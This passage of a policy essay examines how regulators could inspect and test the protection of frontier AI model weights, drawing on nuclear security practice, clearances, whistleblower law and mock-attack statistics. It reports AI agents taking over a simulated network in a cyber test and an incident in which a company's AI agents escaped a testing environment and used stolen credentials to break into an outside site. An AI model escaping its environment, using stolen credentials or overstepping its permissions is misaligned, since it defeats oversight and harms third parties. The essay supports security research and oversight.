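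Anthropic does not promise security against the more capable states, so it has in effect already granted itself a version of the exemption. In nuclear power, however, the government accepted the remaining risk.

#### Who should pay, and who should do the work

A developer should pay for measures that change how it runs its own business. Only the developer can limit how many employees can access the weights, or accept slower research on an isolated network. It also profits from the model that creates the danger, and reactor operators pay for their guards for the same reason. These measures make up much of SL4, including the expensive parts, but a developer that spends billions on training should be able to afford the locks and hardware.

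The government has to provide the protections that a company cannot buy. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of staff vetting, which they call the best private approximation of a security clearance, but they are unsure whether it is good enough. A company cannot search intelligence files to check whether an applicant works for a foreign intelligence service. It also cannot deter a foreign government by threatening consequences. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible work on AI security, and a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states came first in importance.

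Some of the necessary equipment does not exist yet, and a single developer may not find it worthwhile to invent a tamper-proof device that all its rivals will then use. Gekker and colleagues want public investment in security that a company cannot justify commercially. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort. In the version on the website of its publisher, the think tank IFP, the National Security Agency would help develop software audits.

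These proposals are less independent of each other than they appear. Sella Nevo also led the 2024 RAND study and is a senior author of the priorities paper. Several of his co-authors on that paper work for Irregular, a firm that sells security audits to AI developers and, as the paper discloses, could profit if governments followed the paper's advice. The case for some public money is still fairly strong, because companies have less to spend on security than states have to spend on espionage. But taxpayers would be subsidising some of the richest companies in the world, and a developer might take bigger risks if it expected the state to pay for guarding the result. In return for funding, the government should at least insist on full access for its inspectors.

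#### Whether a company can fairly fail

A security rating describes what attacks a developer's protections can withstand, without judging whether the developer is to blame for their limits. It would be unfair to fine a developer because a thousand foreign specialists spent a billion dollars and got in, but the rating should still show that such an attack could succeed. Similarly, if a bridge can carry only ten tonnes, it would be reckless to leave off the sign saying so because nobody knows how to build a stronger bridge.

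The regulator should therefore give two answers. It can fail a company for leaving out measures it could have taken, and order the company to add them. Separately, it should state which attackers the weights are safe from, even if the company has done everything anyone could ask. A developer might then meet every requirement and still be publicly described as "not protected against a determined state". For some models that would be tolerable. If the theft of a model would be catastrophic, and neither the company nor the government can protect it, the company should not train it yet. Fairness to the company is a poor reason to let it go ahead, because the people harmed by a stolen model would have had no say.

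### Turning a published requirement into questions

The nuclear method works because engineers can turn the secret numbers into design requirements. If they know how many attackers a plant must withstand and how much explosive those attackers carry, they can calculate how thick a wall must be and how quickly guards must arrive. They cannot derive firewall settings from an attacker's budget of $1 million in the same way. For AI, an inspector would have to work mainly from the list of required measures, which are often vague.

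One of RAND's SL3 requirements is that authorised staff use the weights only through a software interface that reduces the risk of illegitimate copying. An inspector could break it down like this:

1. Has the developer listed every machine that stores or loads the weights?
2. Did the inspector's own search find only machines on that list?
3. Does everyone who works with the weights, including administrators, have to use the approved interface?
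4. Does the interface refuse when the inspector asks for a copy from an ordinary researcher's account?
5. Does it also refuse an administrator?
6. Has the developer closed every maintenance or emergency account that could go around the interface?

A "no" to any of these questions is a failure, or at least an exception that the developer must explain. The sixth question would expose automated accounts that can make a good rule meaningless. The developer could publish all six questions without helping a thief. It should keep the list of machines and the account names secret, and it should also keep any "no" secret until it has fixed the fault.

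The words "reduces the risk" are harder to deal with. Almost any interface reduces it a little, so somebody has to set a figure. Suppose the regulator said that no account may extract more than 1% of the weights in a month. A thief with one stolen account would need 100 months to extract them all, by which time the model would be worthless. With ten accounts, it would take ten months, which is uncomfortably quick. The limit should therefore apply to the whole company rather than to each account. The regulator could then publish the figure safely, because knowing it would not let a thief go faster.

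A public standard with secret details can work for AI, but an AI regulator could publish more than the NRC does. RAND's numbers would help an attacker much less than the NRC's would, because they describe a general class of attacker and not any one company's defences. The regulator could publish a description of the attacker, the requirements and most of the thresholds, and keep secret only the facts about particular networks. Outsiders could then argue about whether the standard is strict enough, which they cannot properly do for reactors.

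A company could answer "yes" to every question and still have its weights stolen, because the list is based on expert opinion about what stops a given attacker, and that opinion could be wrong. Nuclear regulators guard against the same problem by testing reactors' defenses with mock attacks.

### When the attacker is an AI agent

RAND described its attackers by how many people and how much time and money they have. AI agents reduce how much of each an attacker needs. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, gives the results of the institute's hardest test yet, in which models try to take over a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Its median run took 15.4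 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

RAND's SL1 assumes an amateur attacker with a budget of $1,000. At the median price, that would pay for five runs of GPT-6.2 Astra against a network built to follow many of the practices that security professionals recommend. The model would count as an SL1 attacker by budget, but what it did places it some way higher on RAND's scale.

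There are good reasons not to conclude that SL3 has failed. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network while they worked. The simulated company was not a frontier developer with copy-resistant interfaces and an insider threat programme. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges but none in the top "elite" category.

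The safeguards help only temporarily, because anyone can remove them from a model whose weights are free to download. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that such models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps. If they do, a small criminal gang could have a model like GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027.

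Cheap attempts also make it more likely that an attack will eventually succeed. RAND's scores describe the chance that one operation succeeds, and RAND noted that many attempts together are more dangerous. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is about 64%. At $168 per run, 20 attempts cost $3,360. Real attempts would not be fully independent, because the same model may get stuck at the same obstacle each time, and repeated failures should alert the defenders. Still, a defence that relied on attackers running out of patience has lost much of its value.

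Agents help attackers more on some of the 38 routes than on others. They make it much easier to find software flaws and misuse stolen passwords, but they help less with breaking into a building. A physical limit on outgoing data works as well against a tireless agent as against a person. The SL4 and SL5 measures that depend on hardware and isolation should therefore stay effective longer than those that rely on attackers lacking skilled staff. Agents working inside a developer's own network pose a separate problem because they combine an insider's access with an expert hacker's skills. Thiergart and colleagues have left defences specific to these agents for a later version of the SL5 standard.

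A regulator could keep RAND's levels if it defined attackers by what they can do, for instance "can find and exploit an unknown flaw within a week", rather than by head count. It would also have to revise the levels much faster than the NRC did. After September 2001, the NRC took about 19 months to order operators to prepare for a more dangerous attacker. The UK institute first saw a model take over its small, weakly defended test network in April 2026, and eight months later it reported that two models had beaten its hardest test network.

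## Who is allowed to see the details

An inspector who checks a developer against such a standard has to read the lists of machines, account names and unrepaired faults that the public should not see. Each inspector is one more person who could leak them. Nuclear regulators deal with this risk by restricting the details to cleared reviewers, whom the state has vetted and authorised to see protected information they need for a task.

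That definition contains three conditions that are easy to confuse. Vetting is a judgment about a person's honesty and loyalties. Authorisation is permission to see particular information. Need to know means that the person's current work requires that information. A retired general who has passed the strictest vetting may still have no reason to read the patrol schedule at a reactor, while a newly hired guard may need the schedule tonight but have to wait for a background check.

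### How the NRC applies the conditions

The vetting for Safeguards Information is fairly light. A person goes through an FBI fingerprint check and a background check that covers past jobs, education and references. Whoever is responsible for the document then decides whether the person needs it.

The NRC stations resident inspectors at operating plants. The operator must give them free office space and the same access as its regular employees, and its staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived. Residents mostly monitor reactor safety, so the NRC sends specialists to examine the guards, alarms and security plan. Both kinds of inspector hold federal clearances, but a resident checking a pump doesn't need to see the plan for repelling an attack.

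Some outsiders are exempt from the background check because of their office. Members of Congress are exempt, and so are their staff if the government has already fingerprinted them for an earlier check. Governors, state homeland security advisers and the state employees they designate are also exempt. The exemptions cover only the background check, so a governor's aide can still see the document only if they need it.

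Even opponents of a nuclear plant can sometimes read protected details. A group contesting a licence at an NRC hearing may ask for Safeguards Information if it needs the information to argue a specific point and the person who will read it has the skill to use it. If the two sides disagree about whether the group needs the information, the hearing's presiding officer decides. When an AI developer tells an outside evaluator that a document is too sensitive to share, the evaluator can complain or withdraw, but normally has no comparable official to appeal to.

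### Testing a model and inspecting its protection

Governments already have a good deal of access to frontier models, but mostly to test what the models can do. Testers give a model tasks and study the results, and they could do this for months without learning anything about the network around it. An inspector of weight security examines that network, including who can log in and which machines hold copies of the model.

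Most current arrangements cover testing. A briefing from an employers' association, *Trump Administration Reverses Course Increasing Oversight of AI*, says the US government's agreement with developers provides for evaluations and safety tests before release. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that outside checks mostly covered narrow technical questions about models. Developers also obtain security certificates, such as ISO and SOC 2, but these are ordinary business standards that were not written with foreign intelligence services in mind.

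The lack of inspections is due more to the difficulty of getting permission than to a shortage of AI experts. Gomez and colleagues argue that ordinary IT and security auditing skills transfer well to checking access controls, logs and weight protection, while testing the models themselves takes scarce AI specialists.

The White House accord of September 2026 might help. Six companies promised to work with an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether their internal controls were working (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The other deadlines concern safety teams,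 technical safety controls and board reviews. A company could meet them all without letting its auditor see how it guards its weights.

### Who could do the job

Five kinds of reviewer are plausible. The US candidates are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA).

| Reviewer | Access it has now | Can its staff hold clearances? | Expertise in information security | Who pays |
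|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Models before release, by agreement | Yes, as federal employees | Can draw on NIST, which writes federal security standards | US taxpayers |
| NSA | A role in classified assessments of models' hacking ability | Yes, as a condition of the job | The deepest of the five | US taxpayers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models, by agreement, sometimes with safeguards off | Yes, through British vetting | Strong on how models attack networks | British taxpayers |
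| EU AI Office | Information and models, on demand since August 2026 | Yes, through vetting by member states | Newer, but can appoint outside experts | The EU budget |
| Private auditors | Whatever the developer agrees to | Only with a government sponsor | Ranges from general accountants to specialist hackers | Usually the developer |

CAISI is the natural American choice because it already works with the companies and is not an intelligence agency. But SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* describes it as having an unstable leadership history and no permanent legal standing. A developer could reasonably ask who would hold the list of its unfixed security flaws if a later administration closed the office.

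The NSA knows the most about the attackers that worry Washington, and its staff are already cleared. But it has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. If it found a flaw in a developer's software that also existed in the systems of a government it spies on, it would have some reason to keep quiet about it. The agency's habits of secrecy are also a drawback if the public is to learn the verdict. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* notes that the executive order of 2026 moved assessment of models' hacking ability into a classified process, away from the public-facing approach of earlier AI policy.

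Britain's AI Security Institute has impressive technical skill but little authority. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes three years of testing models and states that the institute does not want to impose requirements on developers. In November, the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British regulation (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

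The EU AI Office can demand information, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also agree to give it their unredacted safety frameworks. California's redaction clause lets companies give the state less. But the leading American developers keep most of their staff and weights outside Europe, which makes the Office's job harder, and the US government may object to a foreign body holding details of their defences. Nuclear practice suggests that this objection need not prevent access, since the NRC can let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency see Safeguards Information.

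Private auditors could start soonest. But an American firm can get clearances for its staff only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it and it needs access to classified information. A developer's security plan is usually not classified, so auditing one usually wouldn't qualify. Congress solved the equivalent problem for nuclear power by requiring FBI checks for people who read Safeguards Information, including private employees. It could require the same checks for AI auditors.

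Payment is the more familiar worry, because an auditor hired by the developer can lose the contract by reporting bad news. A British precedent shows that a review paid for by the company can still be critical. From 2010 the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei funded a centre in Banbury where staff whom the British state had vetted for high security clearances examined its equipment and source code. A board chaired by the head of Britain's cybersecurity agency oversaw the work, and the state controlled the board's report. In 2019 the board reported publicly that it could give only limited assurance about the risks to national security.

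A similar arrangement would probably be best for AI. A public body would choose the reviewers, borrow specialists from the NSA or private firms when needed, and bill the developer. Confidence in the verdict should still depend on how much the reviewers had seen, which a proposed scale of AI Assurance Levels is meant to grade.

### Examiners inside the company

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would put federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The precedents it cites are federal oversight of large banks, the inspection of nuclear power plants, and the Pentagon staff who work in weapons contractors' factories. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would check safeguards during a model's development.

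Their remit includes whether safeguards protect a model "from theft and misuse", so they would inspect the security of model weights as well as test models. They would check whether companies have the safeguards required for each level of a federal hazard scale. The proposal limits their role to national security and excludes content moderation and business decisions.

That last boundary would be hard to maintain. If an examiner concluded that too many researchers could copy the weights, the remedy would slow research, and whether to do that is a business decision. The proposal also leaves out which agency would employ the examiners, what clearances they would need and who would pay them.

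The argument for permanent examiners is that they could notice failures such as Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters. Someone who visited once a year and read the policy would probably have missed that problem, but an examiner who worked in the building and had a login could have looked for the filter's records and found none. Permanent examiners would also learn which rules the staff quietly ignore.

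But examiners who work with a firm for a long time can become too sympathetic to it, and even when they notice a problem, they may not get it fixed. The Federal Reserve's own review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank concluded that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but failed to make the bank fix them quickly enough. The NRC limits how long a resident inspector may stay at one plant, partly to keep the inspector's judgment independent. A similar program for AI developers would need such a limit, and also a ban on examiners going straight to work for a developer they have examined. That ban would be hard on examiners because developers pay so well.

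*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of the options open to Congress. A bipartisan draft called the SAFE AI Act would embed government evaluators in companies to test models before internal or external use, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on independent verification organisations. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the government would license these organisations and each very large developer would have to retain one, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026).

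ARI (2026), an American campaign group, proposes starting with government examiners and letting accredited private verifiers assist only once the market for them is robust enough to resist capture by the companies. That order seems right for protecting model weights. A licence can show that a private verifier is competent, but it does little to ease the verifier's fear of losing a customer when there are perhaps only six to be had.

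GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes a quicker route, in which developers would voluntarily host independent evaluators and give them access much like an employee's. It recommends that evaluators start now by assessing how the company monitors its internal AI agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. The assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Part of this work is relevant to theft, because an agent with excessive permissions might copy the weights, but the assessments would leave out much of what an inspector needs to know about human intruders.

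### The reviewer as a route for theft

Each additional reviewer is someone a thief could bribe or whose account a thief could steal. Vetting reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Edward Snowden had a top-secret clearance when he copied NSA files in 2013. Vetting also creates records that would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to approach. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people.

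The fullest attempt to map the risk for AI is Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote it for RUSI, a British defence research institute, with Google's support and advice from 39 experts. Their matrix sets six types of access against seven risks and gives indicative ratings of severity. The access ranges from sending a model questions to reaching its internal workings, its training data and the computers it runs on. The risks are:

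- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- compromised credentials
- access that persists after it should have ended

The matrix covers private evaluators of closed models and leaves out government regulators, so it needs some adapting for an inspector of weight security. An inspector who reads network diagrams and never touches the model cannot easily reconstruct its capabilities or tamper with it. The main danger is that the inspector's knowledge helps somebody else steal the weights, so compromised credentials and lingering access matter much more. If an inspector's login was never revoked and gave access to the security plan, it could do more harm than the access key that Anthropic's contractors misused.

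Suppose 300 employees can already read a developer's security plan. Adding five examiners increases the number of people who could leak it by less than 2%, which is a weak reason to keep the examiners out. But if the same five examiners cover six developers, a spy who recruits one of them gets six plans. A regulator that kept every developer's unrepaired faults in one database would create a better target than any single company.

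Hurel and colleagues base their controls on principles such as giving each evaluator only the access the task requires, ending that access on time and assuming that a breach will happen. They assign each measure to the developer, the evaluator or both. Gomez and colleagues list clean rooms, tiered access and limits on time and speed among the options for auditors. Three measures seem particularly useful for inspecting weight security, and each has a drawback.

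In an on-site reading room, the documents stay with the developer, and the reviewer reads them on an isolated machine with no phones in the room. This prevents bulk copying, and the regulator does not have to build a dangerous database of the documents. But a reviewer can still remember a short secret, such as which maintenance account skips the two-person rule.

Reviewers could split the details, with one seeing the network layout and another the accounts, so that neither could plan a whole theft. But some of the worst faults appear only when someone sees both. For example, a reviewer who reads the access rules without the account list will not find the account that evades them. It is safer to give each company its own small team, which sees all of that company's defences, so that no reviewer knows the weaknesses of several developers.

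A record of who opened which file discourages leaks and helps trace them. But if the developer can see the log in real time, it learns what the inspector suspects and can hide problems before the next visit. The regulator should hold the log, and the developer should see it only after the inspection or if there is evidence of a leak.

### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 shows how badly things can go when a company alone decides who may see the details. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, the outside evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI then fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The first press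 accounts described an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives both sides. On 9 October OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said its investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that it had fired them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but did not say what they had shared.

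Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

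The public evidence does not show who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. A researcher may have permission to talk to an evaluator and still hand over a document that the permission does not cover. If someone carelessly shared passwords or details of an unrepaired flaw, dismissal could be fair, and the NRC's rules also punish careless handling. Removing the sensitive details first would be a good defence if the researcher and the company agreed on which details were sensitive.

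OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the alleged breach and imposed the penalty, all while METR was investigating OpenAI. A nuclear operator also disciplines its staff, but federal rules define what information is protected, and a worker who suspects retaliation can take the case to the government. Other OpenAI employees now have to guess how frank they can be with an evaluator their employer invited in.

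### Protection for people who report bad news

Since 1978, federal law has protected nuclear workers who report safety concerns. A worker whose employer punishes them for reporting can complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days and may win reinstatement and back pay. The worker has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. NRC rules also forbid employment agreements that discourage anyone from taking information to the NRC.

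Legal protection does little good if the regulator mishandles the report. In March 2007 a former security manager wrote to the NRC that guards at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. The NRC referred the allegation to the plant's operator, Exelon, which found no evidence for it. That September a New York television station broadcast a guard's video of colleagues asleep. The plant had resident inspectors throughout, so the case also shows that permanent examiners cannot replace employees who are willing to talk.

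AI workers have much patchier protection. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. METR is none of these, so the act would probably not protect an employee for what they told METR. It does not cover METR's own staff either. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and guarding model weights poorly is often legal.

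Lawmakers know about the gap, and the British committee included whistleblower protection in its list of ten. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups wrote that under voluntary transparency, companies decide how much to reveal. They demanded mandatory independent audits as a minimum, but listed whistleblower protection only among further measures that deserve attention. For secret security arrangements, whistleblower protection should be part of the minimum, because outsiders cannot spot the problem from published material.

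A law for AI should let employees and contractors report a serious weakness in how a developer secures its model weights to a named regulator, even if the weakness breaks no rule, and it should override any confidentiality agreement that forbids this. It should protect someone who sends the regulator a network diagram through a secure channel, but not someone who posts the diagram online. The regulator would have to run that channel and staff it with people who have security clearances, and it should not give the reporter's name to the developer.

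Outside reviewers need a different kind of protection, because a developer can punish them by ending the contract or suing. American law on financial auditors offers a model. If an auditor reports to a listed company's board that management has failed to deal with a serious illegal act, the company has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it does not, the auditor must send the commission the report by the end of the next business day. This duty protects the auditor as well as investors, since a client can hardly blame an auditor for a report the law required. A reviewer of an AI developer who finds that anyone with a maintenance account could copy the model's weights should have the same duty to tell the regulator, with the same short deadline.

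## How an inspector tests a claim, and what a passed test shows

A reviewer with full access and a duty to report problems still has to find them. Suppose a developer tells its regulator that nobody can copy the model weights without a second person's approval. An inspector can read the policy, examine the controls that enforce it, or have someone try to steal a copy.

These methods can give different results. If the software exempts a forgotten maintenance account, the developer passes the document review but fails the inspection. If the developer then closes that account, every setting matches the policy, but a hired attacker phones the help desk, pretends to be two engineers who have lost their passwords, and approves the copy once as each of them. An inspector who examined the approval software would have found nothing wrong, because the weakness was in how the help desk identified callers.

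### Paper plans and impressive fences

Both kinds of failure have happened at nuclear plants. In 2004 reactor operators were writing new security plans to meet the tougher design basis threat. Wells (2004), in *Preliminary Observations on Efforts to Improve Security at Nuclear Power Plants*, told Congress for its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that the NRC was giving these plans "largely a paper review". Forty reviewers had six months to review the plans for 65 sites, and they generally did not visit the sites. The twelve plans GAO read contained little except an industry template, which put the guards' defensive positions "where necessary". A plan this vague will nearly always pass, because it promises to follow the rules and contains almost nothing an inspector could show to be false.

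Visits to plants revealed faults that no document would have shown. One guard was asleep on duty. A security officer had falsified his log to show that he had checked vital areas when he was elsewhere in the plant. Wells complained that the NRC often put such problems in a category that let the operator fix them without anyone checking the repair.

A plant can also look well protected to an inspector and still do badly under attack. In 2006 GAO described one with cameras, bullet-resistant guard posts and a barrier of boulders and concrete blocks. In each of three mock attacks, at least some of the attackers got into the protected area. In two they reached their targets, although it was unclear whether the guards had "killed" them first. Once the guards had accounted for as many attackers as the design basis threat includes, some of them left the posts that covered the hole in the fence, even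 though a real enemy could have sent more people. The operator said it spent another $37 million on security over the next six months, and the plant did adequately in a second round of attacks.

In February 2026, after two decades of these exercises, the NRC reported that they still reveal weaknesses that inspectors cannot readily see in security plans. But the attackers try only a few routes, so they may miss a failure elsewhere, such as a sleeping guard on the far side of the plant. A regulator therefore needs all three methods and should be suspicious of a verdict based on only one.

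### How a mock attack works

The NRC now tests each reactor site at least once every three years, compared with about once every eight years before September 2001, according to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. The test procedure changed in 2026, but the earlier version is the better model for AI.

The NRC tells the operator the date about ten weeks ahead, both for safety and because the plant needs two sets of guards that day, one to take part and one to keep protecting the plant from real attackers.

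Inspectors then spend a week at the site. They tour it, study the protective strategy and use a model of the plant to play out possible attacks, with help from members of US Special Operations Command. They also choose a "target set", which the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* defines as the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. For instance, if any one of three pumps could keep the core cool, the attackers would have to disable all three.

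The inspectors outline the attacks, and the mock attackers work out the details. There are currently two teams of mock attackers, one managed by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, and the other by the power companies Entergy and NextEra. Once the inspectors have approved the attack plans, they give copies to the operator, whose staff need them to organise the referees. Over the next two weeks the attackers rehearse, and the operator can object to anything it considers unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. The few people at the plant who see the plans must keep them from the guards.

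In the final week the attackers try to reach the target set, using laser equipment and weapons that fire blanks. The inspectors put each attack into one of four categories:

- effective, if the guards protected the target set
- marginal, if the attackers "destroyed" part of it before the guards stopped them
- ineffective, if the attackers destroyed all of it
- indeterminate, if something went wrong with the exercise and nobody could tell who had won

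Defenders failed in two of the 33 mock attacks in 2025. The NRC has rated every such failure since 2018 as a finding of very low security significance. That label is strange, because a real attack would probably have damaged the reactor.

The NRC is stricter about repairs. Its officials told GAO that inspectors do not leave a plant until the operator has corrected the problem or put sufficient temporary measures in place. At the plant where the guards left their posts, the inspectors waited until the operator had installed extra equipment. An AI regulator should copy this rule. A developer can often fix a weakness the same day by disabling an account, so it would have less excuse for delay than a plant operator who has to move a guard tower.

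### Complaints about realism

GAO watched three of these inspections and thought the guards sometimes knew too much. The attack usually came soon after the agreed period began. During a safety check before one exercise, an employee made gestures that may have told the guards which targets to expect. One plant used volunteers with no security background as referees. Danielle Brian, executive director of POGO, a group that campaigns for better government oversight, had already told the NRC that two weeks' notice would be enough (*Speech by POGO's Executive Director Danielle Brian*, 2004).

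GAO also pointed out that the exercise ends as soon as the guards stop the attackers. If that happens at the fence, the inspectors learn nothing about the defences inside. A test of an AI developer's security would have the same flaw if the testers gave up after failing to get a first password, since a real thief might buy one from an employee.

Operators think the exercises are unrealistically hard on the guards. Simulated weapons and safety pauses can make guards lose a fight they would have won, and some tactics, such as entering through a narrow unguarded opening, are hard to simulate fairly. King, the NRC's senior staff official, accepted much of this in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). Inspectors will assess some of these tactics without acting them out. King also planned to evaluate an industry-written scoring system that would limit how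 many features of the design basis threat the attackers may use in one exercise. Such a limit would make exercises easier to compare, but operators would learn which combinations of features attackers never use.

#### One company on both sides

Before 2004 the mock attackers were often guards from the plant being tested or from other plants, and they weren't very good at attacking. The NRC asked the industry to create a professional team. NEI gave the contract to Wackenhut, a security company that already guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. Wackenhut would often attack its own guards, and it had a reason to go easier on them than on its competitors' guards.

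Wackenhut's record made this look worse. In June 2003, its guards at a government nuclear site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, got unusually high scores in a similar exercise. Wells told Congress that, according to investigators, the guards might have cheated. They had allegedly studied the attack plans in advance and disabled the sensors that registered when a guard was shot.

After members of Congress protested, Wackenhut agreed to recruit attackers from rival firms, keep each attacker away from his or her home plant, and have the head of the attack team report directly to its chief executive. Rivera, Raspa and Mulley (2006) examined these promises for the NRC's inspector general in *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program*. They considered the steps reasonable and thought the inspectors watching the exercises could probably detect cheating. But nobody could guarantee that the two halves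 of the company would keep secrets from each other, and the NRC had no power to enforce the promises.

Rivera and colleagues also recorded an objection from the industry, which had been reluctant to have a single professional team. Its representatives worried that with practice the attackers would become better than the design basis threat. Foreign hackers also get better with practice, so an AI regulator should welcome a team that does. The regulator should also bar any firm from attacking defences that it built or is paid to run.

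#### Letting operators run the test

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners substantially changed the programme (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Operators may now take a larger part in writing the attack scenarios. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will stop running exercises and will only observe one that the operator conducts. Inspectors will also stop using the words "effective" and "ineffective" in their reports. The NRC set the new inspection procedure to start on 1 July 2026. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) puts the resources needed for the whole revised security programme at about half the previous level.

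In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), NRC official Jeremy Groom defended the changes, saying that operators know their plants better than the NRC does and that without the labels both sides would concentrate on what they could learn. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Edwin Lyman, a physicist and longtime critic of the industry, compared the future exercises to professional wrestling.

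Groom is right that a bad mark gives an operator a reason to argue about the scenario when it should be fixing the fault. But a regulator also needs a verdict, and King acknowledged that the NRC would no longer formally decide who won. The NRC has twenty years of earlier results to use. An AI regulator would have none, so it should not begin by only observing while developers run test attacks on their own defenses.

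### What a run of failed attacks proves

Defenders who win every mock attack have proved less than they might think. Call the chance that a single attack succeeds *p*. If *n* attacks are independent and equally capable, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, statisticians usually set that expression equal to 5% and solve it:

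*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The answer is called the 95% upper bound.

| Attacks, all failed | Upper bound on the chance that one attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If an attack's true chance of success were above 63%, the defenders would stop three attacks in a row less than one time in twenty. But 63% is not an estimate of that chance. The true figure could be 1%, so three tests cannot distinguish an excellent defence from a fairly poor one.

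Thirty tests do much better, but 9.5% is still uncomfortable if the attacker can keep trying.

By this measure, the nuclear programme has weakened. The Congressional Research Service (2012) counted 136 inspections up to 2010, typically with three mock attacks each. The NRC later cut the number of attacks to two, and in January 2026 to one, plus an exercise that the operator runs and inspectors observe. If only the NRC-run attacks are counted, the bound from a single clean inspection has risen from 63% to 95%. King's staff wanted to return to two attacks, because one may end quickly or test only one route, but the commissioners kept it at one. The NRC also has other evidence, including ordinary inspections and earlier years' results, so it knows more about a plant than the bound reflects.

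Attacks on a computer network can be far cheaper than a mock battle. At the price of the UK AI Security Institute's runs with GPT-6.2 Astra, thirty attacks would cost about $5,000. Even if all thirty failed, the formula would not justify announcing a bound of 9.5%.

Repeated runs of one model are not independent, so thirty runs may provide little more evidence than three or four attempts by different teams. A regulator would learn more from a mix of models and human specialists with different starting points, such as a stolen laptop, a supplier's account or a job in the data centre.

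The formula also assumes the defences stay the same throughout. Suppose the developer changes its software every week and the testers make one attack a week for thirty weeks. By the end, the first attack is evidence about a network that has since changed 29 times. Some changes will have made it safer, but one careless change can open a route that none of the earlier attacks could have used.

The most troublesome assumption is that the real attacker is no better than the tester, because more tests cannot correct it if it is wrong. If a hired team fails 300 times, its own chance of success is probably below 1%. A foreign intelligence service that has bribed an engineer and knows of a software flaw no one else has found could still have a 50% chance. Any claim based on a test should therefore state what the testers were able to do.

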